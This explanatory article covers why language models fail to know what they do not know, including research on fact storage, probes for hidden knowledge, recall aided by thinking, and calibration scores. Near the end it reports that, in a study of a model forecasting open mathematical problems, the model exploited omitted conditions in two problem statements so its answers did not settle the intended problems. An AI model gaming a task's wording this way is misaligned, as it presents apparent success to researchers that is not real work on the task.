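# Why language models do not reliably know what they do not know

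## What it means for a language model to know something and to say so

Researchers use "self-knowledge" to mean a large language model's ability to tell which questions it will answer correctly. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer a wide range of factual questions without looking anything up, but they also produce false answers in the same fluent style, an error called hallucination. Here, "know" refers to what a model can produce from its training and does not imply understanding or awareness.

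### How facts get into a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a model may receive "DEEPSEEK" as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). To produce any answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the tokens so far. The software then picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

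The computation takes place in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are set by the model's parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when the model makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text, and the algorithm raises the probability of the token that actually came next. Formally, it minimises the average of −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that the model gives to a training text x. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by rewarding answers that people or other models have rated highly.

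Neither stage has a separate step for storing facts. Facts gradually end up in the parameters because they help with prediction. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tracked this process one update at a time. They took partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a fictional government of Mars, into the training text. Some passages appeared once and others ten times, 100 updates apart. The probability of the right completion jumped after each encounter, then fell as training continued on other text, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each doubling of the time since the last encounter erased about the same share of the gain.

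A model therefore learns a frequently repeated fact faster than it forgets it. Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact recurs at intervals longer than some threshold, it will never become probable enough for the model to give it as an answer, however long training lasts. They extrapolated this threshold from fitted curves and did not observe it, but it would explain why models do badly on rare facts. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), which also used OLMo, the frequency of a fact in the training text strongly predicted whether the model could recall it. In the *LMEnt* (2025) experiments, however, a model learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining in a pattern that frequency alone did not explain.

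Birthdays are particularly hard because no pattern links one person's birthday to another's. Kalai and colleagues derived a lower bound on error for such facts. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound applies to well-calibrated base models, whose probabilities match how often they are right.

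### A model compared with a database

A database consists of separate records, and a query for a birthday either finds a record or returns nothing. *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Yates and colleagues, 2021) compared this behaviour with that of GPT-3, then one of the largest language models. Wikidata, a public database of facts, explicitly recorded that the mathematician Alan Turing had no spouse. GPT-3's top continuation of "Alan Turing married" was "Sara Lavington", with a score of 21%. It continued "the first woman on the moon was" with the names of Sally Ride and Eileen Collins, two astronauts who never landed there.

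A current assistant is unlikely to get either example wrong, but it still computes its output in the same way. For any input, the model produces a probability distribution over next tokens, so some continuation is always available. The survey *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) notes that a structured database can return a blank, while a language model always "guesses".

A language model produces "I don't know" when training has made that continuation more probable in context than the competing names or dates. It doesn't have to search for an answer and fail first. Kalai and colleagues point out that a non-hallucinating system would be easy to build from a question-answer database and a calculator. It would answer a fixed set of questions and respond "I don't know" to everything else. It can do this because it has a list of what it contains.

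*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that a model that gives every string of text a positive probability must also have a positive probability of producing false strings. That probability could be tiny, so we cannot infer from this alone how often a model will err.

Databases have large gaps too. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) reports that Freebase, a collaboratively built database, was missing the place of birth for 71% of the people in it. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) describes the open-world assumption, under which a statement absent from a database may be true or false. But researchers could count the missing birthplaces in Freebase by going through its records, and nobody can do that with a model's parameters.

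The nearest substitute is to question the model on a huge scale. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) describes starting from a single subject, such as the engineer Vannevar Bush, and asking the model for statements about it. Each new name in the replies then becomes a subject in turn. One such crawl of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini took 27 hours, cost $3,500 and yielded 101 million statements about 2.9 million subjects. In *GPTKB v1.5*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) spent $14,000 on a crawl of similar size with the larger GPT-4.1. The result mixes true statements with false ones. *GPTKB Studio* (2026) notes that it is also only a lower bound on what the model holds, since the wording of the questions affects what comes up. If a birthday is missing from the crawl, the model may lack it, or the questions may not have elicited it.

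### Having a fact, having information about it, and reporting that information

People who say a model "knows its limits" often conflate three things. The model may have the fact. It may also contain information about whether it has the fact, in that its internal activity or its probabilities differ between questions it can answer and those it cannot. And its output may report that information through a hedge, a percentage or a refusal.

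Researchers still dispute how to define what a language model knows. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) counts a fact as being in a model's parameters if at least one phrasing of the question gets the right answer with a probability above a chosen threshold. This test is generous, because a model may pass it and still fail when a user asks in ordinary words.

A language model can have information about a fact without having the fact itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the mechanism that registers whether a person or thing is familiar appeared to operate separately from the mechanisms that retrieve details about it. If so, a familiar name could trigger the familiarity signal even when the model lacks a particular detail.

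A model can also carry information and never report it. Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, trained a small model only on Classical Chinese texts, with no post-training. They measured its perplexity, which is higher the less probability the model assigns the text, on 92 real historical events and 92 invented ones. Perplexity was on average 2.39 times as high for the invented events as for the real ones, and 4.24 times as high for a further group of prompts that attached a fictional deed to a real historical figure, such as a poet presenting the emperor with the art of flying. The model's probabilities therefore separated real history from invention, but this may be because the invented pairings of names and deeds were unfamiliar, which is weaker than checking whether they were true.

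None of this showed in the model's text. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 3.5% of its responses to unfamiliar questions and 8.3% of its responses to familiar ones, whereas a useful warning would appear more often on unfamiliar questions. Chen and colleagues trace the pattern to the training texts, in which officials often open with "this foolish minister does not know" and then give a detailed answer. The model writes such phrases without drawing on any information about what it knows. The researchers call the difference between the two rates suggestive, because they measured it in a single training run. Of the eight models they tested across three languages, six separated real events from invented ones, but none expressed uncertainty accordingly.

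Post-trained models can have the right answer and still give a useless report of whether it is right. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 items and, for most items, asked the model after it answered whether to keep or withdraw its answer. The items mostly tested skills such as learning, attention and social reasoning, so the results bear only indirectly on factual recall. On four of the tasks, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got every item right but withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers. Four Gemini models and one Qwen model kept nearly all their answers, right or wrong. Cacioli finds this second pattern consistent with a system that monitors its accuracy but doesn't act on it, though a record of kept and withdrawn answers can't distinguish that from a system that has no information about its accuracy.

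### The four cases

Suppose a user asks a model for the birthday of Maud Ferrisby, a fictional minor poet born on 9 March. The model either has the date in its parameters or does not, and it either answers or declines.

| | The model answers | The model declines |
|---|---|---|
| **The model knows the date** | "9 March": a correct answer | "I don't know": the user loses an answer that the model could have given |
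| **The model does not know the date** | "14 June": a fabrication | "I don't know": a correct abstention |

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid of this kind to score models. The grid is hard to fill in because a single answer does not prove whether the model knew. A correct answer may be a blind guess, which is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question and about once in 365 times on a birthday. A wrong answer may come from a model that has the fact but fails to recall it. The grid also gives a model credit for never fabricating if it declines every question, and for never withholding a fact if it answers every question, though neither habit shows self-knowledge. Self-knowledge shows only over many questions, when a model declines more often on those it would have got wrong.

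The user's problem is that "9 March" and "14 June" in the left-hand column look alike, and anyone who could tell them apart would not have needed to ask. Kalai and colleagues tested a real case by asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The true date is in autumn. Asking three times exposed the guessing here, but most people ask once, and if the model had repeated the same wrong date, the answers would not have revealed the guessing.

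Models also give wrong answers to medical and legal questions, where errors can do more harm than a wrong birthday for a poet. *PhantomBench* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that the rarer a concept is in the training text, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it. Medicine and law are full of rare, specialised terms, so errors are especially likely there, and people who ask a model because they lack expertise are poorly placed to catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. It also cites early evidence that reliance on these tools encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny.

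### Three kinds of unanswered question

A model may have good reason not to answer a question even when its own memory is not at fault. A particular model may not know the answer to "On what day was Maud Ferrisby born?", but a search or a larger model might supply it. No one can answer "Which line did Ferrisby think of on her last evening and never write down?", so the helpful response is to say that nobody knows. If she published two books, "When did Ferrisby's book come out?" is ambiguous, and the model should ask which one the user means. If the model only says "I don't know" in each case, the user can't tell these problems apart or work out what to do next.

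Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether models can distinguish a fault in the question from a limit of their own ability. They asked each model to answer the question, label it as ambiguous or lacking information, or label it as beyond the model's abilities. Their category for faulty questions also included many that nobody can answer, so the test does not separate those from ambiguous ones. They counted an answerable question as beyond a model's abilities if that model failed to answer it correctly. They scored each kind of recognition from 0 to 100, with credit for catching the relevant cases and a penalty for confusing the two kinds.

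On knowledge questions, all 18 models scored lower at recognising their own limits than at recognising faulty questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 29 on its own limits and 72 on faulty questions. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 4 and 70 without its extended reasoning mode. The pattern was less consistent on mathematics problems, where several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, scored higher on their own limits than on faulty questions.

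The result for knowledge questions makes sense given how the two tasks differ. An ambiguity or an impossible request is usually visible in the wording, so a model can learn to detect it like any other feature of text. The question about Ferrisby's birthday has the same form as one about Einstein's, and which is harder depends only on what the model's parameters store. Many older tests of whether models "know what they don't know" use questions that nobody can answer, so the labels are the same for every model. A high score on these tests may show that a model is good at sorting questions, but it doesn't show whether the model would detect that it has never learned Ferrisby's birthday.

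## Facts a model stores, facts it can recall and facts it never says

Whether a model knows Maud Ferrisby's birthday depends on how it is tested. A model might complete a passage from her biography with the right date, give a wrong date when a user asks for it, and get it right if it can write notes before answering. Two overlapping teams at Google Research and the Technion in Israel have proposed two definitions of knowledge that are precise enough to compare. One is based on how well a model ranks possible answers, and the other on what it can produce under different conditions.

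### Two definitions applied to one fact

In 1985 the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. What would it take for a model to know this?

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They start with a question and a set of plausible answers, some right and some wrong. A scoring method uses information from the model to give each answer a number. They then form every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer, and compute

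K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

At K = 1, every right answer ranks above every wrong one. Suppose the question is which bassist helped to form Love and Money, and the candidates are Paterson, who is the right answer, James Grant, Stuart Kerr and Neil Cunningham. If the scores put Paterson above Kerr and Cunningham but below Grant, the band's singer, then K is 2/3, because the right answer outranks two of the three wrong ones. The full definition averages K over all the ways of phrasing the question.

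The result depends on where the scores come from. External scores use only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability that it would write "Bobby Paterson", or that it would reply "correct" when shown that answer. Internal scores can also use the network's internal activity as it processes the question and the answer. Gekhman and colleagues read this activity with a probe, a small classifier that they trained to separate right answers from wrong ones. They say a model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain.

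Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, test a model using only its answers, so they can include commercial models whose internal activity outsiders cannot inspect. In their terms, a model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one test that closely resembles its training text. It *knows* the fact if it passes every question in a set of ordinary ones. They ask each question eight times, and the model passes a question if more than half of its gradable answers are right.

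Both encoding tests for the band Love and Money use the start of its Wikipedia article, which names the three musicians from Friends Again and breaks off just before Paterson's name. In one test the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question at the end of the passage. The four ordinary questions come without the passage. Two ask, in different words, for the bassist who formed Love and Money, and two ask for the band that Paterson formed. If a model names Paterson every time but cannot name the band when asked about him, it encodes the fact without knowing it.

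A model can meet one of the two definitions and not the other. It may rank Paterson first internally but always answer "James Grant". It then has hidden knowledge of the fact but fails Calderon and colleagues' questions, and it counts as encoding the fact only if the Wikipedia passage prompts it to give the name. A model that passes all their tests can still have a K below 1 if it ranks an unusual form of Paterson's name below Grant's. Calling a fact "unknown" to a model could mean that the model fails any one of these tests.

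### Right answers that the model never gives

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used about 1,700 questions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another model judge which were right, and added the true answer if the model had not produced it. They then scored the answers with three external methods and with the probe.

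The probe ranked answers better than the best external method for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, so an external K of 0.5 would correspond to an internal K of about 0.7. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Most of Llama's advantage came from the external method of asking the model whether a given answer is correct, which did better than using the probability of writing the answer. Proposing the right answer and asking the model about it can therefore reveal some of what the model fails to say.

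One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma put 76% of its probability on "BMW" and about 1% on "Volvo", and never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. It was more likely to write the right answer than the wrong one in three of the eight right–wrong pairs. Asking it to check each answer ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

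Yet the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 0.465 probability of being correct, and "Volvo" 0.080. K depends only on the order of the scores, so it can be perfect without a strong signal that any answer is right.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it. The figure was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which included the model giving the true answer a probability below 1%. The probe can't recover these facts in normal use, because someone who already has the answer must add it to the list of candidates. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the missing true answers to the list would have raised it to 32.0%.

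A trained probe might pick up a pattern in the answers instead of detecting a fact stored in the model. Gekhman and colleagues removed factual overlap between the training and test questions. They also trained the probe on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to compare answers to the same question instead of detecting easy questions. But the training and test questions were of the same four types. The right answers in training all matched the dataset's wording, while the wrong ones came from unusually random sampling. The probe could have partly learned what a typical right answer looks like.

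Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested this more directly on eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They took questions on which a model failed to select the first token of the right answer, and tested whether a probe could still pick out that token from the model's internal activity. The alternatives were the first tokens of right answers to other questions of the same type, so the probe could not succeed just by recognising the right kind of answer. It succeeded in 27% to 31% of the failures. An identical probe trained on randomly assigned labels succeeded in 10% to 15%, so roughly a third to a half of the first probe's successes needed no real signal.

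The remainder is evidence that some right answers leave a trace inside models that get the question wrong, but it is harder to tell which ones. Ruscio and Thompson also read the internal activity with two other methods, and all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures. They call the tokens "decodable" and warn against treating them as the model's beliefs. A model may also have a trace of the first token without having the whole answer. When Ruscio and Thompson artificially strengthened the right first token, models began correctly in 83% to 93% of the failures but gave a fully correct answer in only 31% to 38%.

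Other work questions how much a probe can reveal about what a particular model knows. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that a model's internal activity mainly reflects whether it is drawing on stored associations, which can also produce false answers. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), a model's own activity predicted whether it answered factual questions correctly only about 5% better than another model's activity did, and only where the models disagreed. The evidence for hidden knowledge in small open models is good, but the 40% gap depends on one kind of probe and one phrasing of each question.

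### Stored facts that ordinary questions miss

Calderon and colleagues applied their definitions to 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models, which gave more than 4 million answers. They asked the ordinary questions with and without thinking, which is text a model writes to work towards an answer before giving it. They never allowed thinking in the encoding tests, to make it harder for a model to work out a fact it had not stored. They then assigned each fact to one of five profiles for each model.

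| Profile | What it means | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
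| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 1.6% | 4.0% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. Without thinking, these models could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts according to the paper's summary, or 26% to 34% according to its detailed results. In both sets of figures, failures of recall were far more common than missing facts.

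They also conclude from the Gemma models that greater size improves storage more than recall, but recall improved with size too. Without thinking, the smallest model recalled about 6% of the facts it had encoded, and the largest about 47%. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the 27-billion-parameter model than in the smallest one, but the larger model has far more stored facts that it could fail to recall.

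Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, since encoding requires one success out of two and knowing requires four out of four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, it would encode 99% of the facts but know only 66%, even though all the tests were equally hard. Real results for the same fact are not independent, which makes this effect smaller. A fairer comparison uses only the two direct questions, which ask for the same name as the encoding tests. GPT-5 failed at least one of these questions for 17% of the facts it encoded, which is a substantial recall problem but only about half the gap on all four questions.

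Completing a Wikipedia passage may also be too easy a test of storage. The passages average 116 words, and a model might infer the missing name from the details in them. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to screen out answers that seemed guessable, but they could not check what the commercial models had trained on. Gemma 3 1B encoded only 14% of the facts, which suggests that weak models can guess few of the answers from the passages, but a stronger model can make better guesses from the same clues. A model that has memorised a sentence may also be able to finish it without being able to use the fact anywhere else, so the test shows storage only in the limited sense that the model can retrieve the words in one context.

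Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, used the OLMo 2 models because their training data is public and could be checked. They wrote four-option questions about people and things whose names appeared in that data exactly once. The 7-billion-parameter model chose the right option 54% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A probe on its internal activity scored 84% at separating correct from incorrect answers, and Ye and colleagues take the difference as a failure to retrieve stored facts. They also caution that the two measures are not directly comparable, and the 84% is not a share of facts stored. The 32-billion-parameter model answered 68% of these questions correctly, while the probe's score stayed at 84%. The results support the idea that a model can retain usable information from a single mention, but they don't show how many facts it stores and fails to recall.

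The figure of 95% to 98% is also weak evidence about facts outside Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers are likely to include it in training, and they aimed for facts that models would probably encode. They discarded more than half of their 5,000 candidates, mostly because a question was ambiguous or trivial, or had several answers. A model is less likely to store a detail from a specialist manual, a local by-law or the one short biography of a poet than a fact from the opening of a Wikipedia article.

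A model's parameters cannot contain facts about events that happened after its training. OLMo 2's accuracy was 70% to 83% on material from its training text and 33% to 44% on later events, depending on model size. Ye and colleagues removed questions about later events that any of the models had answered correctly without seeing answer options, which lowers the accuracy on later events.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

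For models the size of Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts are more of a recall problem than a storage problem, though researchers have often attributed errors on them to a lack of storage. Calderon and colleagues tested this by using visits to a Wikipedia page as a rough measure of how well known its facts are. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the first group and 63.3% from the second. In the smaller Gemma models, rare facts were much more often missing altogether.

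A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when the question gives B and asks for A, which researchers call the reversal curse. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text and 74% when the question reversed that order. When the questions came with four options, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the link in both directions and have trouble only recalling it in reverse.

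The multiple-choice result has another explanation. A reversed question about Bobby Paterson includes "Love and Money" among its options, so a model could consider each band and check whether Paterson was its bassist. That requires only the link from the band to the bassist. Options can also help a model that has not stored the fact at all. The largest OLMo 2 model chose the right option for 44% of the questions about events after its training, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

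Controlled training experiments also suggest that the reverse link may be absent. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, taught models invented facts in one order and tested them in the other. Models that learned by predicting the next token scored close to 0%. Methods that trained models to fill in hidden words raised reversed accuracy to between 17% and 100% on three sets of facts. Accuracy fell back to 0% when the researchers never hid the name the reversed question asked for.

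In the models that succeeded, the internal activity for a fact and for its reverse remained far apart, which Coda-Forno and colleagues take as a sign that the models had stored two separate entries. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), training on both orders made forward and reversed accuracy nearly identical, which also suggests that the order of the training text causes reversal failures.

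These experiments used small models and facts that appeared in only one order. A large model's training data probably includes many popular facts in both orders, so the model may store both links and still fail to recall one. For an obscure fact, it may store only the link in the order the text used. Calderon and colleagues count both cases as recall failures because they treat the fact as a single proposition. If models store the two directions separately, some of these recall failures are gaps in storage.

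### How thinking brings facts back

In models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues had classed as encoded but not directly recalled. It recovered less than 20% of the facts that the models had not encoded. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20 percentage points on rare facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's by 19 points on reversed questions and 12 on direct ones.

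This is surprising, because the questions need no chain of reasoning. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues investigated the cause in *Thinking to Recall* (2026), mainly with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can answer with thinking on or off. In one experiment they replaced the model's thinking with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original thinking. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a second set. A single copy of the phrase helped less.

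A model processes each token through a fixed number of layers, so extra tokens, even meaningless filler, allow more computation before the answer. On the first set, the benefit grew until the filler reached about 2,000 tokens and then declined, and filler never fully matched real thinking.

The content of the thinking also helps. When the researchers asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer and gave the rest of the list to the model with thinking off. It answered correctly, but filler of the same length did not help. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts improved recall more than filler did. *Thinking to Recall* calls this effect factual priming.

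The same process can mislead a model, because the model may invent the related facts. On the harder set, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the thinking were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the gap may arise because hard questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

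Asking a model to think step by step does not reliably produce these gains. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, which were not specially trained to think, it raised the chance of at least one right answer in eight attempts but made the models less consistently right. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to reason do not use their best approach to recall by default, and that further training with rewards can improve recall.

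### When "I can't recall" is accurate

Suppose a model encoded Ferrisby's birthday from a short biography. A user asks for the date and wants an immediate answer, but the model cannot produce it. "I can't recall" would be accurate, even though the model could complete the sentence in the biography. "I never learned that" would be false, and "I don't know" could mean either. If the user then allows time to think and the model arrives at 9 March, "I can't recall" was still accurate when the model had to answer immediately.

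A small change to a prompt can also determine whether a model retrieves a fact. Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success between formal and conversational versions of their questions, but individual questions can still succeed in one form and fail in another. Ruscio and Thompson varied the layout and instructions around the same question and found 18 to 45 such cases in each of their eight models. When they copied internal activity from the successful version into the failing one, the model produced the right first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with 0% to 12% when they copied it from a different question. They had searched for these cases, so their results do not show how common such reversals are.

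Whether a model's report about what it knows is accurate depends on the question and on how much thinking the model does. A user who is told "I can't recall" might reasonably rephrase the question or allow more time, while a fact the model never learned calls for a search. In the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested, 10% to 20% of facts could be recalled only with thinking. They point out that to use thinking only where it helps, a model would need to recognise when direct recall is not enough. Their results do not show whether models can do this, because the researchers left refusals out of the grades and did not ask the models to predict which facts they would recall.

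## How self-knowledge is measured

To test whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly, researchers get a confidence score for each answer and check the scores against which answers were correct. The method used for each step affects how well the model appears to predict its own accuracy.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence

Suppose a model answers "9 March" when asked for Maud Ferrisby's birthday. The most direct measure of its confidence is the probability of that answer, which the model already computes. If it gave "9" a probability of 0.6 and then gave "March" 0.5, the whole answer has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. But this is the probability of only one wording. A model that splits its probability between "9 March" and "March 9" may look unsure of the date when only the format is in doubt.

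Outsiders often cannot get these probabilities for commercial models. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had to leave OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's models out of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* for this reason. They also point out that step-by-step reasoning distorts the measure, because a model that has written "therefore the answer should be: C" will give C a high probability on the next line even if its reasoning was poor.

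Two other methods, both named by Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022, have the model estimate correctness directly. For P(True), researchers show the model the question with its own proposed answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and record the probability it gives to "True". How the answer is worded then matters much less. P(IK), short for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of its chance of being correct. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to make this estimate using how often the model succeeded over many attempts at each question. The estimate can help decide whether to search before answering, but it cannot use information that emerges only while the model works out its answer.

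Stated confidence is the number or phrase a model writes when asked how sure it is. This measure works with any chatbot, but models tend to give round numbers. When Michael and colleagues asked models to estimate lifespans, 91% of the confidence levels that ordinary chat models gave were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% for reasoning models. In a comparison using GPT-4o and two Llama models, stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than token probability, but the models had reasoned step by step first, which inflates token probabilities.

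Researchers can also ask a model the same question several times and measure how often its answers agree. If seven of ten answers are 9 March, the agreement is 70%. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, which is no more agreement than random guesses would show. This method needs no access to the model's internals, but it multiplies the computation needed, and someone has to decide which answers count as the same. It measures consistency, so a model that gives the same wrong date ten times scores 100%.

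Abstention gives only a yes-or-no signal. Ren and colleagues note that most abstention methods compute a confidence score and decline to answer when it falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold makes the model decline more often without improving its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A count of refusals therefore reflects both self-knowledge and caution, and cannot separate them.

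A study of confidence can miss some expressions of doubt. In 54 cases, the models that Michael and colleagues tested replied "maybe" or "I'm not sure" instead of giving the requested numbers. The researchers had no rule for scoring these replies and left them out.

### Three scores for ten answers

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions and each gets six right. They differ only in the confidence they state.

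| Stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five answers, of which four are right, and 40% for the other five, of which two are right | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% for the six right answers and 85% for the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

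ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

The model that assigns 95% or 85% confidence gets all six of its 95% answers right, a gap of 0.05, and none of its four 85% answers right, a gap of 0.85. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.37.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability that an answer is right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A wrong answer at 85% adds 0.7225 to the total before averaging, and a right answer at 95% adds 0.0025.

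AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. For the model that says 80% or 40%, the right answer has the higher confidence in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 2, and the two tie in 10. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5) / 24 = 0.71. Gekhman and colleagues' K also compares right answers with wrong ones, but only within a single question, while AUROC here compares answers across questions.

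A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. Any model can achieve this by always stating its average accuracy. All its answers then fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so the ECE is zero. But every pair of answers is tied on confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random guessing. A user with time to check only four answers would have to choose them at random.

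The model that gives each answer either 95% or 85% confidence is overconfident. At those levels, about one answer in ten should be wrong, but four are. Yet a user who discards every answer below 90% keeps all six right answers and none of the wrong ones. Researchers can correct inflated confidence by comparing it with the model's results on earlier questions. This wouldn't help with the model that always gives 60%, because any adjustment would still give every answer the same number.

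The scores have other weaknesses. ECE depends on how confidences are divided into bins. If one bin ran from 80% to 100%, the ECE in the last row would fall from 0.37 to 0.31 with the same answers and confidences. ECE also does not show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so Michael and colleagues separately report overconfidence (average confidence minus accuracy). AUROC depends on the mix of questions. A model can score well on a test that combines capital cities with minor poets' birthdays just by recognising which type is harder. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, so a poor score could come from either.

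### A model's forecasts for open mathematical problems

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, applied all three scores to problems that nobody had solved. In August 2026 they had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, each with a probability of success between 50% and 99%. All were in geometric analysis, which uses calculus to study curved shapes and spaces. The model then worked on them until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. Lean, a program that checks each step of a proof, verified the solutions.

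The model attempted all 100 problems, but the main analysis counts only 87. Eight had been solved before the model gave its forecasts, and three were not clear true-or-false questions. In the other two, the researchers' wording omitted a condition and the model exploited the omission, so its answer did not settle the intended problem.

The model's mean stated probability for the 87 problems was 0.617, which implies about 54 successes. It solved nine, a rate of 0.103.

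| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model was overconfident in every band, so its ECE of 0.513 equals the gap between its average stated probability and its success rate. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time. If it had known its success rate in advance and stated 10.3% for every problem, it would have scored 0.093, but that forecast would not have helped in choosing which problems to attempt.

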